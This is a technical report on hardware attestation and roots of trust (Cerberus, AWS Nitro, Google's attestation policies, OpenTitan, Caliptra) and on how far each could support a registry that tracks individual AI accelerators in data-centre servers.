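In 2019 Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu gave OCP a common design for accelerator modules. Vaid wrote the following year that Intel's Habana Labs, AMD, NVIDIA and Xilinx had announced plans for compatible products. He also described a plug-in control module for servers that holds the management controller and a root of trust. He said the next step would be to include it in OCP's accelerator designs. Such a module would give a chassis of accelerators a board identity, but it would not give each accelerator its own identity.

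Russinovich and Kelly gave a similar account in 2022 in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. They wrote that Azure used Cerberus to protect the firmware of its management controllers, and that GPU chassis typically have a management controller too. This suggests that Cerberus protects some of Azure's GPU chassis, though they did not say so. They also introduced Hydra, a management controller with a built-in root of trust, designed with the chipmaker Nuvoton, and Caliptra, a shared design for putting a root of trust inside the accelerator itself.

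Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, an undated public code repository, describes a newer custom chip that stores customers' encryption keys inside the server. One of the chip's processors runs root-of-trust firmware derived from Cerberus and supports SPDM. Microsoft plans to install the chip in every new server in its data centres.

Outsiders can read this firmware and build it themselves, which makes it easier to look for flaws or backdoors, but reading the code does not help them tell which chip is in which server. The root-of-trust chip would again identify a server. Its documentation does not mention Maia, Microsoft's own line of AI accelerators, so it is not evidence either way about what root of trust Maia has.

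### The Open Compute Project's requirements of 2020 and 2023

In November 2020, OCP turned the pattern of one platform querying its components into a general specification. The revised edition, *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023), has contributors from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Intel and others. It shows the influence of Cerberus in accepting Cerberus messages as an alternative to SPDM.

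The platform has to find out which devices are present, collect their measurements, and verify their certificates and signatures. It then accepts each device or takes another action, such as repairing or isolating it. The verifier can be the server's processor, its management controller, or a trusted outside service.

Palmer and colleagues require each component to provide its own proof. A network card may pass on messages for a drive connected behind it, but it cannot provide the drive's proof. Applied to the example server, this rule would require a separate proof from each of A1 to A8, even if they shared one board with a single controller. Separate proofs would suit a chip registry much better than a combined result in one Cerberus register.

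The specification is weaker on record-keeping:

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| A device has a unique identity key that never changes | Required |
| A certificate links that identity to the company that provisioned the device | Required |
| A device signs its response to a challenge | Required |
| The platform checks the certificate chain up to the provisioner's root | Required |
| The platform builds an inventory of devices, including their owners | Optional |
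| The platform compares the inventory with a list of expected devices | Optional |

An operator could therefore follow the specification and check all eight accelerators whenever the server starts, without keeping a list of them. The expected list can contain the identities of particular devices or only approved firmware, and it would expose a swap of A3 only if it contained device identities. Palmer and colleagues list a device registry among the system's participants, but they do not require anyone to keep one or open it to outsiders.

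Darpana Munjal Loodu of Microsoft guided the June 2023 revision, which added detailed rules for SPDM. Devices that use the protocol must support version 1.2 or later, including commands that let an owner install its own certificate beside the maker's. They must also answer challenges, which SPDM itself leaves optional. These rules make it more likely that one operator's software can query accelerators from several makers, but they don't prove that a particular accelerator complies. Manufacturers must supply a statement of conformance, and a buyer would need to see the one for that accelerator.

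The specification leaves each operator to make some of the decisions that matter most to a registry: who may request an attestation, whether to admit a device that cannot provide one, and what to do when a device's certificate expires while the device is in a warehouse.

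## 2017 to 2026: AWS Nitro and attestations that customers can check

AWS publishes a root certificate that lets customers check signed statements from Nitro, the hardware system underlying its cloud. Google's papers on Titan and Microsoft's on Cerberus describe no comparable check for customers. Nitro is therefore a good test of how much an outsider can learn about hardware from an operator's signature.

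AWS launched Nitro in 2017 and describes it as the platform for all EC2 instances launched since the beginning of 2018 (AWS, 2024). EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud) is the company's service for renting out computers, and each rented computer is called an instance. Most instances are virtual machines, but customers can also rent a whole server, which AWS calls bare metal.

### The cards, the controller and the security chip

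AWS put its root of trust on a separate card, rather than between a processor and its flash memory as in Titan and Cerberus. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server as a main board, whose processors run customers' work, and one or more Nitro Cards, which are small self-contained computers. The cards handle networking, storage and management, so everything that enters or leaves the server passes through them. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs their hardware.

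The main card, called the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust for the whole server. An encrypted drive attached to it holds the firmware for the other parts, and the controller must start correctly before it can read that drive:

1. Code in the controller's boot ROM measures and verifies the early firmware in flash memory.
2. A TPM guards the keys for the later stages. If nothing has changed, those keys decrypt the data that the controller needs to continue.
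3. If something has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.

An error in the ROM code would undermine every later check, so AWS used mathematical proof (formal methods) to look for errors in the boot code.

The Nitro Security Chip gives the Nitro Controller control over the main board. The chip controls the reset pins of the processors and the baseboard management controller, and it holds both in reset when the server starts. The Nitro Controller completes its own secure boot, checks the main board's firmware, and only then instructs the chip to release the processors.

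Once the server is running, the chip also intercepts attempts to write to the main board's flash memory. This matters most for bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the processors directly and no hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can stop them from altering the firmware. Without the chip, one customer could leave malicious firmware for the next.

AWS's own accounts differ on which part is the root of trust. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a conference talk (Wilson, 2026), names the security chip. The technical documentation names the controller, and is the better guide because it explains how the controller directs the chip.

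AWS can also attach a controller to a computer it did not design. For its Mac instances, it puts a Nitro Controller and an Apple Mac Mini in one metal enclosure and connects them with a Thunderbolt cable. The controller's identity is tied to its own card, so it would stay the same if a technician replaced the Mac.

### AWS's own record of its chips

Dave Brown, the AWS vice president for computing and networking, explained how a Nitro chip gets its identity in a December 2024 keynote, transcribed in Ernest Chiang's *Think in Context*. During manufacture, each chip generates a secret that never leaves the silicon and becomes the basis for a key pair. AWS adds the public key to what Brown called its secure manufacturing record. AWS can use this record to recognise its own chips, as Google can with its non-public Titan registry.

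At each stage of start-up, the system creates and signs a new private key and destroys the previous one, much as DICE does. The resulting chain of signatures lets AWS verify the chip's identity, its firmware version and whether it is a production part. Until a server passes this check, it has only limited access to the rest of AWS.

Brown also described how Graviton4, a general-purpose processor that AWS designs, and the Nitro chip verify each other and then set up encrypted communication, using a key exchange tied to the host's identity. Two Graviton4 processors in one server do the same. A processor that doesn't belong in the server should fail this check.

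This account comes from a keynote rather than a published protocol, and Brown did not extend it to GPUs or to Trainium, AWS's own AI accelerator. A second report of the talk, Price's *Highlights from Monday Night Live*, adds no technical detail on this point, but it mentions that AWS now builds Nitro cards into its storage enclosures. The number of Nitro keys in AWS's record is therefore not a count of servers, much less of accelerators.

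### From enclaves to whole instances

Customers cannot query the manufacturing record, but they can get an attestation document, which AWS introduced with Nitro Enclaves in 2020. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that examined the system from outside, describes an enclave as a locked-down virtual machine. The enclave takes processor cores and memory from a parent instance and cannot move to a different one. Its image file contains an operating-system kernel, a boot command line and at least two archives of files.

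The hypervisor measures the image and puts the results in numbered registers, or PCRs. For an image with two archives, the main one is

PCR0 = H(Z || H(K || C || R1 || R2)),

where H is the SHA-384 hash function and Z is 48 zero bytes. Trail of Bits noticed that the formula does not mark where one part ends and the next begins. If R1 is "AB" and R2 is "CD", an image with "ABC" and "D" gives the same PCR0. The company found no way to exploit this at the time, but it recommends that verifiers also check PCR1 and PCR2, which cover the parts separately.

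Some enclave registers hold measurements of things other than code. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes PCR4 as a hash of the parent instance's ID and PCR8 as a measurement of the image's signing certificate. An enclave in debug mode has only zeroes in its registers, so a verifier that compares them with real reference values will reject it.

AWS later extended attestation to whole instances. In May 2022 it released NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that the Nitro System provides to an instance. On 23 September 2025 it announced EC2 instance attestation, which also covers "instances with AI chips and GPUs" (AWS, 2025). Before this, customers could configure an instance to lock out their own administrators but could not verify that a running instance had that configuration. They can now build a machine image with a reference measurement of its contents and compare that measurement with the one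 NitroTPM reports.

The registers have different meanings in this newer document. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR4 measures the boot code, PCR12 measures the command line passed to it, and PCR7 measures the policy for which signed boot code may run. The approved boot code contains hashes of the software it may load, so a single measurement can cover the whole image.

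PCR0 and PCR1 would normally hold measurements of the earliest boot code, which AWS controls. AWS sets them to constant values so that it can update that code without breaking its customers' checks. As a result, customers cannot tell from these registers whether AWS has changed the code.

### What the document contains

The Nitro Hypervisor signs attestation documents for both enclaves and instances with a key whose certificate chains to AWS's root. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives the document format for enclaves, and *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives a nearly identical one for instances.

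| Field | Content | Physical part identified |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | ID of the Nitro hypervisor module that issued the document | No board or accelerator specified |
| timestamp | Time of creation, in milliseconds | None |
| digest | Name of the hash function, SHA-384 | None |
| pcrs or nitrotpm_pcrs | Measurements of software and configuration | None specified |
| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed the document | No board or accelerator specified |
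| cabundle | Root and intermediate certificates | None specified |
| public_key (optional) | A key that a verifier can use to encrypt its reply | None |
| user_data (optional) | Data that the customer's software adds | Depends on the software |
| nonce (optional) | The verifier's challenge | None |

AWS does not define any of these fields as the serial number of a board or an accelerator. The module ID comes closest to identifying a host, but the specification does not connect it to a key in the manufacturing record.

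Names in the certificates may also help identify a server. Certificates for zones and individual instances contain host and enclave names, according to the description of a third-party verification tool on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. AWS could presumably look up which server a name referred to on a given day. An outsider would need AWS's records to do this, and would still not learn which accelerators the server contained.

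Two NitroTPM registers have labels that sound closer to hardware. PCR2 is for "extended or pluggable executable code" and PCR6 is for "host platform manufacturer specifics". Even if PCR2 included an accelerator's firmware, two accelerators of the same model with the same firmware would produce the same measurement. AWS does not list a unique device number among the contents of PCR6.

### A check from challenge to result

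Suppose AWS runs the example server and assigns all eight accelerators to one virtual machine. An AI company wants to run its model there. It has encrypted the model's weights, and its key service should release the decryption key only to a virtual machine that started from the approved image. When the company built that image, it recorded the reference values PCR4 = a and PCR12 = b.

1. The key service generates a nonce n and sends it to the instance.
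2. Software in the instance creates a temporary key pair. It requests an attestation document that contains n and the temporary public key.
3. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document D, producing s = Sign(private key, D), and returns both.
4. The key service takes the certificates out of D. The bundle runs from the root down, so the service reverses it to get a chain from the signing certificate up to the root.
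5. It compares the root with a copy it already trusts. AWS publishes the root's fingerprint, a short hash that begins 64:1A:03:21, so the company can check the copy when it first downloads it.
6. It verifies each signature in the chain, checks that no certificate has expired and confirms that each intermediate certificate may sign others.
7. It computes Verify(signing certificate's public key, D, s).
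8. It compares the nonce in D with n, PCR4 with a, and PCR12 with b.

If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only software holding the corresponding private key can read the reply. Customers who use AWS's Key Management Service can leave these steps to AWS and only need to write the reference values into a policy.

The same check gives these results when something in the example changes:

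| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An attacker sends an old document | Fails, because the nonce is wrong |
| Someone alters the boot code in the image | Fails, because PCR4 is wrong |
| An attacker supplies a different root | Fails, because the fingerprint is wrong |
| A technician replaces A3 with the same model | Passes |
| The customer starts the same image on another server | Passes |

Both passes are acceptable to the AI company, because its key went to the right software each time. They are failures for a chip registry, because in one case an accelerator has left the server and in the other the customer's work has moved to eight different accelerators.

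AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the register measurements reflect only an instance's initial boot state. The image itself therefore has to prevent unwanted changes after start-up.

AWS also does not use certificate revocation lists, so it instructs verifiers to turn off that check, according to *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, Rust Digger's copy of AWS's instructions. Short-lived certificates partly replace the lists. AWS News' *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2023) gives the signing certificate's lifetime as three hours, so a stolen signing key would soon become useless. But the root certificate lasts 30 years, and AWS would have to warn verifiers some other way if it were compromised. The signing certificate is also unsuitable as a registry entry because it would expire before an inspector's next visit.

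### Who has to trust AWS

Anyone with the published root can verify a Nitro document, including a regulator who receives one from a customer. But Trail of Bits cautions that AWS owns both the signing key and the infrastructure, so a verifier has to trust AWS completely. AWS could sign a false statement about its own machine, and the check would succeed. With SGX, Intel's older technology for isolated computing, Intel holds the attestation key and a cloud company runs the machine, so a false statement would require a failure at Intel or a flaw in its hardware.

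AWS does offer a chipmaker's signature for some processors. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes two arrangements, and the choice depends on how the customer rents the machine:

| Type of rental | Key that signs the report | Does it identify one processor? |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Host, a server reserved for one customer | A key unique to the AMD chip | Yes |
| Shared server | A key that AMD issues for AWS | AWS describes no per-chip identity |

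Both keys chain to AMD's root, so both show that the processor is a genuine AMD part. Only a customer who reserves a whole server gets an identity that would be useful in a registry, and that identity is for the processor, not for any accelerator in the same server.

The optional user_data field could be used to link an accelerator to a Nitro attestation document. Software in the instance could send a nonce to A3, receive a response signed with A3's vendor key, and put a hash of that response in user_data. AWS's signature would then cover the hash, and the registers would show which image had collected the response. A verifier who had inspected the image could conclude that software they trusted had received A3's response. AWS would not be vouching for A3, because it signs whatever the software puts in the field. The image would also have to check that A3 was a local device rather than one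 responding over a network.

### One root or several

AWS divides its cloud into partitions, groups of regions that it runs separately. Its ordinary commercial regions share one partition, while China and the European Sovereign Cloud each have their own. If each partition had its own root, a registry would need several roots for a single operator.

AWS's documentation does not make clear whether all its partitions share a root. The China edition of the enclave guide points to a root "for the commercial Amazon partitions", and the European edition of the NitroTPM guide does much the same. Both give the same download address and fingerprint. The partitions may share a root, or AWS may only have reused the text. Both editions warn that services may vary by region.

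The root certificate may differ between AWS partitions. In the copy on Rust Digger, its name follows a pattern ending in ".nitro-enclaves", with "aws.nitro-enclaves" as an example, which leaves room for other partitions to have roots with other names. A customer could check by requesting an attestation document in each partition and comparing the first certificate in the bundle with the published fingerprint.

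### NCC Group's review of 2023

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design in the last quarter of 2022. Redford (2023) announced the result in *Public Report* on 3 May 2023. The review concerned the security of customers' data, particularly the programming interfaces AWS staff use to manage servers.

The reviewers assessed seven claims by AWS. Four are that staff and their tools cannot log in to a host, reach customer content through a management interface, read content on instance storage and encrypted volumes, or read encrypted network traffic. Two more are that the management interfaces always require authorisation and always log access. The last is that hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

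Redford and Kuan (2023) say in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, that they worked mainly from interviews and documents. They spoke to several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and AWS shared some information on screen. They used an AWS system to read the company's internal papers and took no copies. They found no gap in the design that would undermine the seven claims, and judged that the architecture fully supported all of them.

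In their review, Redford and Kuan did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of particular components in depth. They excluded the Nitro Cards, the Nitro Hypervisor, Nitro's firmware and the physical security of data centres. They also wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the finished system matched its design.

These exclusions matter because the hypervisor signs the attestation documents. The review is reasonable evidence that AWS designed its management interfaces to prevent staff from accessing customers' data. It provides little evidence that the signing process is secure, and none of the seven claims concerns the identity of an accelerator.

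Redford and Kuan come closer to hardware tracking in their analysis of the claim about signed software, where they write that Nitro components acquire an identity through a process that is secure from manufacture. They add that nobody can move a component into another environment, because both the components and the environments run checks. This would hinder the reuse of a stolen Nitro Card, but they do not extend the claim to the GPUs in the same server. The reviewers also read an internal document on the certificates that EC2's components use to trust each other, but published no separate assessment of it.

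Wilson's slides say the review affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", but the report covers only seven claims. The slides also introduce the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS launched in 2026 with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof covers how virtual machines are isolated from each other, which NCC Group had left out of its review when it excluded the hypervisor. It does not prove that a particular chip is in a particular server.

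### Nitro beside Trainium and Blackwell

AWS announced in 2024 that it would extend Nitro's encryption to AI accelerators. According to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts*, AWS and NVIDIA were developing a system that combined Nitro with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which uses Blackwell GPUs. AWS said that Trainium2 would support the same end-to-end encrypted data flow.

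The plan that AWSInsider reported was meant to protect customers' data and model weights as they travel between devices. If two chips encrypt the link between them, someone who taps it sees only ciphertext, but the encryption does not give a customer either chip's serial number. The chips may well check each other's identities when they agree on a key, as Graviton4 and Nitro do, but the plan does not include giving customers a certificate for each accelerator.

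Instance attestation is available on several of these machines. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists types with Blackwell GPUs, such as P6-B200 and P6e-GB200, and Trn2, which uses Trainium2. It excludes AWS Outposts, the racks that AWS installs on customers' premises. A customer with a P6e-GB200 instance receives the same kind of attestation document as a customer whose instance has no accelerator. The document covers the software that started the instance.

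AWS must already have much of the missing information, because the Nitro Hypervisor assigns GPUs and other accelerators to virtual machines, and AWS's systems need some way to tell the devices in a server apart. AWS could in principle add a signed list of these devices to the attestation document. The list would be AWS's own statement, so a verifier would still need to challenge each accelerator to confirm it.

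Such a challenge would give a registry less independent evidence about a Trainium chip than about a Blackwell GPU. A Blackwell GPU can have a vendor certificate from NVIDIA, which gives the registry a signature from outside AWS. AWS both makes and operates Trainium chips, so even a vendor certificate for them would come from AWS. Price describes Project Rainier, a cluster for the AI company Anthropic, as having hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. To confirm AWS's count of these chips independently, a registry would need production records from the factory or an inspection of the data centres.

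## 2021 to 2024: Google's signed lists of the devices in each machine

Google already makes a signed list of the devices in a machine, which AWS's attestation documents lack. Google calls this list an attestation policy, and its job schedulers use it to decide whether a machine may receive work. Andersen presented the system in *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale* at a firmware conference on 30 November 2021. The fullest account is Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024).

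### Why one security chip per server was not enough

The Titan chip on a motherboard attests to the software that the main processor runs. In its paper on boot integrity, Google (2024) divides this software into three layers above Titan: the boot firmware, the kernel or hypervisor, and the applications. A modern network card has its own processor and firmware outside those layers. The motherboard's Titan could therefore report that the machine booted correctly while the network card ran altered code.

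Google first responded by adding more Titan chips. In 2017, McCune and Altherr wrote that Google had put Titan on a network card it had designed. They expected that cryptographic protocols between such chips would begin to bind a platform into one entity, making it harder for an attacker to add an unknown device.

This approach works less well for parts that Google buys. Fenner and Andersen, two Google engineers, explain that Google's systems communicate with Titan through proprietary interfaces, which is a problem when Google wants to use off-the-shelf hardware. They proposed new standard interfaces so that data-centre operators could use roots of trust from many vendors.

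Bought-in parts can also contain several roots of trust. One example is the switch tray that connects GPUs to each other in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL system. NVIDIA lists separate security chips for the tray's management controller, its programmable logic chip, its processor's boot firmware and each of its two switch chips. A TPM covers the operating system's boot loaders. The tray therefore has six identities, each with its own key and a certificate chain leading to NVIDIA, and none identifies a GPU.

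The mix of parts also varies from one server to the next, because cloud companies typically configure servers on demand, as Palmer and colleagues point out. A list for each server model would soon be wrong for many machines. Google instead writes a policy for each machine.

### What a policy contains

A policy has one entry for every root of trust Google expects to find in the machine. The example server's policy would have ten entries: one for the operator's security chip, one for the host processor and one for each of the eight accelerators. Google gives six details for each root of trust. The values below, for accelerator A5, are invented.

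| Detail in the policy | Example for A5 |
|---|---|
| Trusted root certificate | The accelerator maker's root |
| Unique hardware identity | A5's serial number |
| Firmware identity | Version 12 of the root of trust's firmware |
| Expected measurements | One value for each boot stage that A5 reports |
| Name of the root of trust | Accelerator 5 root of trust |
| Physical position | Accelerator slot 5 |

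The policy as a whole also has a signature and a revocation serial number, which is separate from the devices' serial numbers. Google uses the revocation number to withdraw an old policy when the machine changes.

Google's policy is useful for tracking because it includes the hardware identity. It accepts only accelerator A5, while a Cerberus manifest that lists only trusted roots and approved firmware would accept any genuine accelerator of the right model.

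The position is weaker evidence than the identity because it comes from Google's own description of the machine. Google's account doesn't describe A5 signing a statement about which slot it is in. Google's automated repair systems use the position to find the part, but it only gives a place inside the machine, so a registry would need another record to find the building.

### How Google writes, stores and revokes policies

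When Google assembles or repairs a machine, it creates a hardware model that defines which roots of trust the machine should have. Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet, updates this model when technicians swap or upgrade parts. The control plane also records which software the machine should run and which root of trust should measure each piece. It combines this record with the hardware model into a policy, signs it and stores it on the machine.

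The signed list, or policy, is kept on the machine being checked so that a job scheduler can assign work without first querying a database. An outage in that database therefore cannot stop the scheduler. An intruder on the machine could alter the policy, but the altered version would no longer match its signature.

Google handles revocation in a similar way. Every verifier's operating system comes with the public keys for checking policies, and the verifier also keeps a local copy of the revocation list. Google sends new versions of the list through the system it uses to revoke other credentials, and can send one quickly in an emergency. Until a verifier receives the latest list, it could still accept a policy that Google has just withdrawn.

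### The check before a machine receives work

Google checks machines at set points, including just before it schedules work on them. The scheduler first reads the policy from the machine, verifies its signature and confirms that its serial number is not on the revocation list.

The scheduler then challenges every root of trust. Let the policy's entry for device i contain a trusted root R_i, a hardware identity D_i, a firmware identity F_i and expected measurements M_i. The scheduler sends a nonce n_i. The device returns its certificate chain, its measurements m_i and a signature s_i. The device passes if all of these conditions hold:

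1. The certificate chain leads to R_i.
2. The identities in the chain match D_i and F_i.
3. Verify(public key, (n_i, m_i), s_i) succeeds, using the public key at the end of the chain.
4. The measurements m_i match M_i.

The machine passes only if every device does. The management controller usually carries the messages between the scheduler and the devices, but Google does not have to trust it. A controller running malicious code could block A5's response, but it could not forge one without A5's private key. It could still forward the challenge to A5 even if someone had moved A5 elsewhere. This is another reason to treat A5's position as Google's claim.

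After a successful check, Google gives the machine short-lived credentials, which its jobs need in order to use other services on the network. If a machine fails, Google's repair system automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software, and the machine stays out of use until it passes.

Google says that failures usually come from bugs in software rollouts rather than attacks, so it automatically stops any rollout that causes a rise in failures. Customers can get similar false alarms with GPUs. Google Cloud warns that its GPU check may report a mismatched measurement, and advises customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. A registry would therefore need to treat a wrong measurement, which often means that software needs repair, differently from a wrong hardware identity, which means that a different device has responded.

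### Replacing accelerator A5

Suppose the example server has policy 311, which lists A5 in slot 5. A5 develops a fault, and a technician replaces it with A9, a new accelerator of the same model with the same firmware.

If Google has authorised the repair, the hardware model changes to show A9 in slot 5. The control plane then writes and signs policy 312, which differs from policy 311 only in its revocation number and the hardware identity for slot 5. It stores policy 312 on the server and adds policy 311 to the revocation list. At the next check, A9 signs the scheduler's nonce, its certificate chain leads to the accelerator maker's root, and its serial number matches the new policy, so the server returns to service.

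The check gives different results if someone interferes with the server:

| Event | Policy presented | Device in slot 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google records the replacement | 312 | A9 | Passes |
| Someone swaps A5 for A9 without authorisation | 311 | A9 | Fails, because the hardware identity is wrong |
| Someone removes A5 and leaves the slot empty | 311 | None | Fails, because one response is missing |
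| Someone edits the old policy to name A9 | Altered 311 | A9 | Fails, because the signature is wrong |
| After the repair, someone puts back A5 and the old policy | 311 | A5 | Fails, because Google has revoked the policy |

After the unauthorised swap, Google's automatic repair could not make the server pass the check by reinstalling its software, because A9 would still be in the slot.

Google would learn from the failed check that A5 was missing, but not where it had gone. It would learn of the loss only at the next check, which might come some time after the theft if the server was idle or switched off.

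A dishonest employee could get around the policy by recording the theft of A5 as an ordinary repair. The control plane would then sign a policy for A9, and the server would pass. Google Cloud recognises that access for repairs is a possible route for an attack, because repair staff and contractors have legitimate reasons to handle the hardware. It says it requires more than one person for administrative actions, but not whether this rule covers changes to a machine's hardware model. An auditor investigating the missing A5 would need the two policies, the repair order and evidence of what happened to the old part.

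### What the policy adds to vendor certificates

Google recommends that each root of trust have a certificate chain leading to its manufacturer. The device keys follow the DICE pattern, so Google can replace flawed firmware and require the new version in the policy without asking the manufacturer for another certificate.

Google's policy therefore relies on vendor certificates and does not need a Google certificate for each accelerator, although standards let an operator issue one. In the example server, the accelerator maker's signature shows that A5 is a genuine device with a particular serial number. Google's signature on the policy shows that Google expected A5 in slot 5 of that server. A5's response to the nonce shows that its key was reachable during the check.

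A registry could use all three. The chipmaker's sales records might show that Google bought A5 but not which server it went into. Google's policies could show that, and an inspector could compare them across the fleet. If A5 appeared in the current policies of two servers, at least one policy would be wrong. Old policies could also show when A5 left a server, if Google kept them after revocation. Google's paper does not say how long the company keeps them.

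This method works only if the root of trust is inside the accelerator, as Caliptra would be. If the root of trust were a separate chip, like a Titan on an accelerator card or the security chips beside the switches in NVIDIA's tray, it would still match the policy after someone replaced the accelerator next to it.

As the operator, Google also decides what goes on the list. It could run accelerators in a machine that has no policy, or leave an accelerator off a machine's policy. The published procedure checks the roots of trust that Google expects and does not describe a search for unlisted devices. This is reasonable for a company protecting its own fleet, since Google has little reason to hide hardware from itself, but it is a serious gap for a regulator, who may need to find hardware that an operator has not declared.

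No public document gives customers or regulators access to these policies. The keys for checking them go to Google's own machines, and Google Cloud's customer guide to checking processors and GPUs does not offer the machine's policy. Intel's verification service sends a GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, which can establish that the GPU is genuine, but only Google's records can show whether Google expected that GPU in that server.

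### Whether the policies cover third-party GPUs

Public documents do not confirm that Google's policies list GPUs from NVIDIA or any other outside maker. Google's 2024 paper on the policies uses a main processor and a network card as its example and does not mention GPUs.

Google Cloud came closest to saying that it checks each NVIDIA GPU against a policy in a September 2024 paper. According to the paper, "trusted peripherals" prove their hardware identity to the control plane, and Google keeps a server out of production if the result does not match the intended hardware. The paper does not define a trusted peripheral or name a GPU maker.

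Google has worked towards a standard way of checking GPUs. Its *PINT (Platform Integrity)*, a public collection of formats and draft standards, included GPU firmware in its scope until Google archived it in April 2024. Google also belongs to an industry group on GPU management with AMD, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu). The Open Compute Project specification for managing GPUs names SPDM as the standard for attestation, so Google's verifier and another company's GPU could use the same protocol.

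The shared software has been slower to arrive. Sun (2023), a Google engineer, designed a way for management controllers running OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, to pass on device identities and measurements. *SPDM Daemon status & Collaboration* (Sun, 2025) reported that Google had published its code for communicating with the devices. But in March 2026 a developer wrote in *bmcweb ComponentIntegrity routes for SPDM attestation* that an earlier attempt at the web interface had lapsed, and that nobody seemed to be working on it for the main project. Google uses internal interfaces to collect measurements, so little can be inferred from this about its own servers. Other operators, however, could not get the same check simply by installing the standard OpenBMC software.

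Google's own TPUs raise the same difficulty as AWS's Trainium chips, since both the vendor certificate and the policy could come from the operator.

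## 2019 to 2026: Maker, owner and tenant certificates on the same chip

Google's attestation policies rely on the certificates that makers install in their devices. Two open hardware designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, also let an operator install an owner certificate beside the maker's. OpenTitan is a separate security chip like Titan, and Caliptra is the root of trust that chipmakers build into processors and accelerators.

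### OpenTitan's creator and owner

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with commercial, academic and non-profit partners, and launched it publicly in 2019. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts the project. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that Google had shipped devices with roots of trust bought from other companies since 2009, but had little or no access to their source code. Titan solved that problem only for Google, whereas anyone can inspect OpenTitan's design, buy the chip or have it made.

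The design separates the silicon creator, which makes the chip, from the silicon owner, which runs its own software on it. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes an identity key for each:

| | Creator Identity | Owner Identity |
|---|---|---|
| When the key comes into being | During manufacture | When an owner takes over the chip, or when a tag tied to the owner's bootloader changes |
| What the certificate covers | The hardware and the first two boot stages | The owner and the owner's bootloader |
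| Who signs the certificate | Usually the creator's certificate authority | The Creator Identity key and, if the owner wishes, the owner's certificate authority |

Suppose the security chip on the example server's motherboard, number 7041, is an OpenTitan chip. A verifier can check it through either of two chains, leaving out any intermediate certificates:

- creator's root, Creator Identity, Owner Identity, application key
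- owner's root, Owner Identity, application key

The owner's chain bypasses the creator, so the creator's revocations don't affect it. If the creator learned that a factory had leaked the secrets of a batch that included 7041, it could revoke the batch's certificates, but servers that check only the owner's chain would still accept 7041. OpenTitan therefore expects the owner to keep a device registry that maps each Creator Identity to its Owner Identity certificate. The owner would look up 7041 there and revoke its own certificate for it.

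An auditor could use the same registry to connect the two identities, but the registry belongs to the owner. The alternative is to use the device identifier that the creator gives each chip for tracking it throughout its life. If the owner copies that identifier into the certificate it signs, anyone holding both certificates can match them. In OpenTitan, this step is optional, and the owner's certificate is meant only for the owner's own infrastructure. For other services, the chip can derive further keys that look random to outsiders, which protects privacy but makes the chip harder to track.

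A creator can also do without a certificate authority. The chip then signs its own Creator Identity certificate, and verifiers look it up in a registry that the creator controls. The registry lets the creator revoke chips individually. Only authenticated parties may add entries, and owners must have a secure way to query the chips transferred to them. Google's private Titan registry does not offer such access to anyone outside the company.

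Nuvoton, a chipmaker, began producing OpenTitan chips in early 2025. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced on 4 March that the chips were shipping in Chromebooks. In 2025 Google had expected data-centre use to follow shortly after the laptops, but a year later it expected the first data-centre deployment later in 2026. OpenTitan matters for accelerators mainly because Caliptra's developers are adapting parts of its design.

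### Why an operator would sign for another company's chip

Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, keeps Caliptra's source code and documentation. The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance (2025) runs from version 1.0 in February 2024 to version 2.1 in September 2025.

Suppose accelerator A3 in the example server contains Caliptra. It has several identity keys, and each depends on more inputs than the one before:

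| Key | What the chip calculates it from |
|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | A secret set during manufacture |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | That secret and field entropy, random bits that an owner can add when the chip arrives |
| First firmware key | All of the above, the owner's configuration and the first changeable firmware |
| Runtime key | All of the above and the firmware that runs afterwards |

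The maker certifies the IDevID. The Open Compute Project's draft specification *Device Identity Provisioning* describes how an owner can certify one of the later keys. Its contributors are Jeff Andersen of Google, who worked on the attestation policies, and engineers from AMD, NVIDIA and Broadcom.

Operators sign certificates for their devices partly for convenience. An operator with devices from five makers has to manage five roots, but if it signs a certificate for every device, its daily checks need only its own root. Another reason is that an operator's checks can carry on after a thief steals a maker's signing key.

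The later keys also give some protection against a thief who extracts A3's factory secret before delivery. That thief can calculate the IDevID but not the LDevID, because the operator adds the field entropy after the chip arrives. This works only if the operator enrols the real A3, since the thief could use the factory secret to build an impostor and present it for enrolment instead.

The choice of key also determines how much a certificate reveals about firmware. A certificate for the first firmware key works only while the chip has the configuration and firmware it had when the owner signed it. The draft therefore allows several certificates on one chip, so an operator can certify the LDevID while a tenant, such as an AI company renting the server, certifies the first firmware key.

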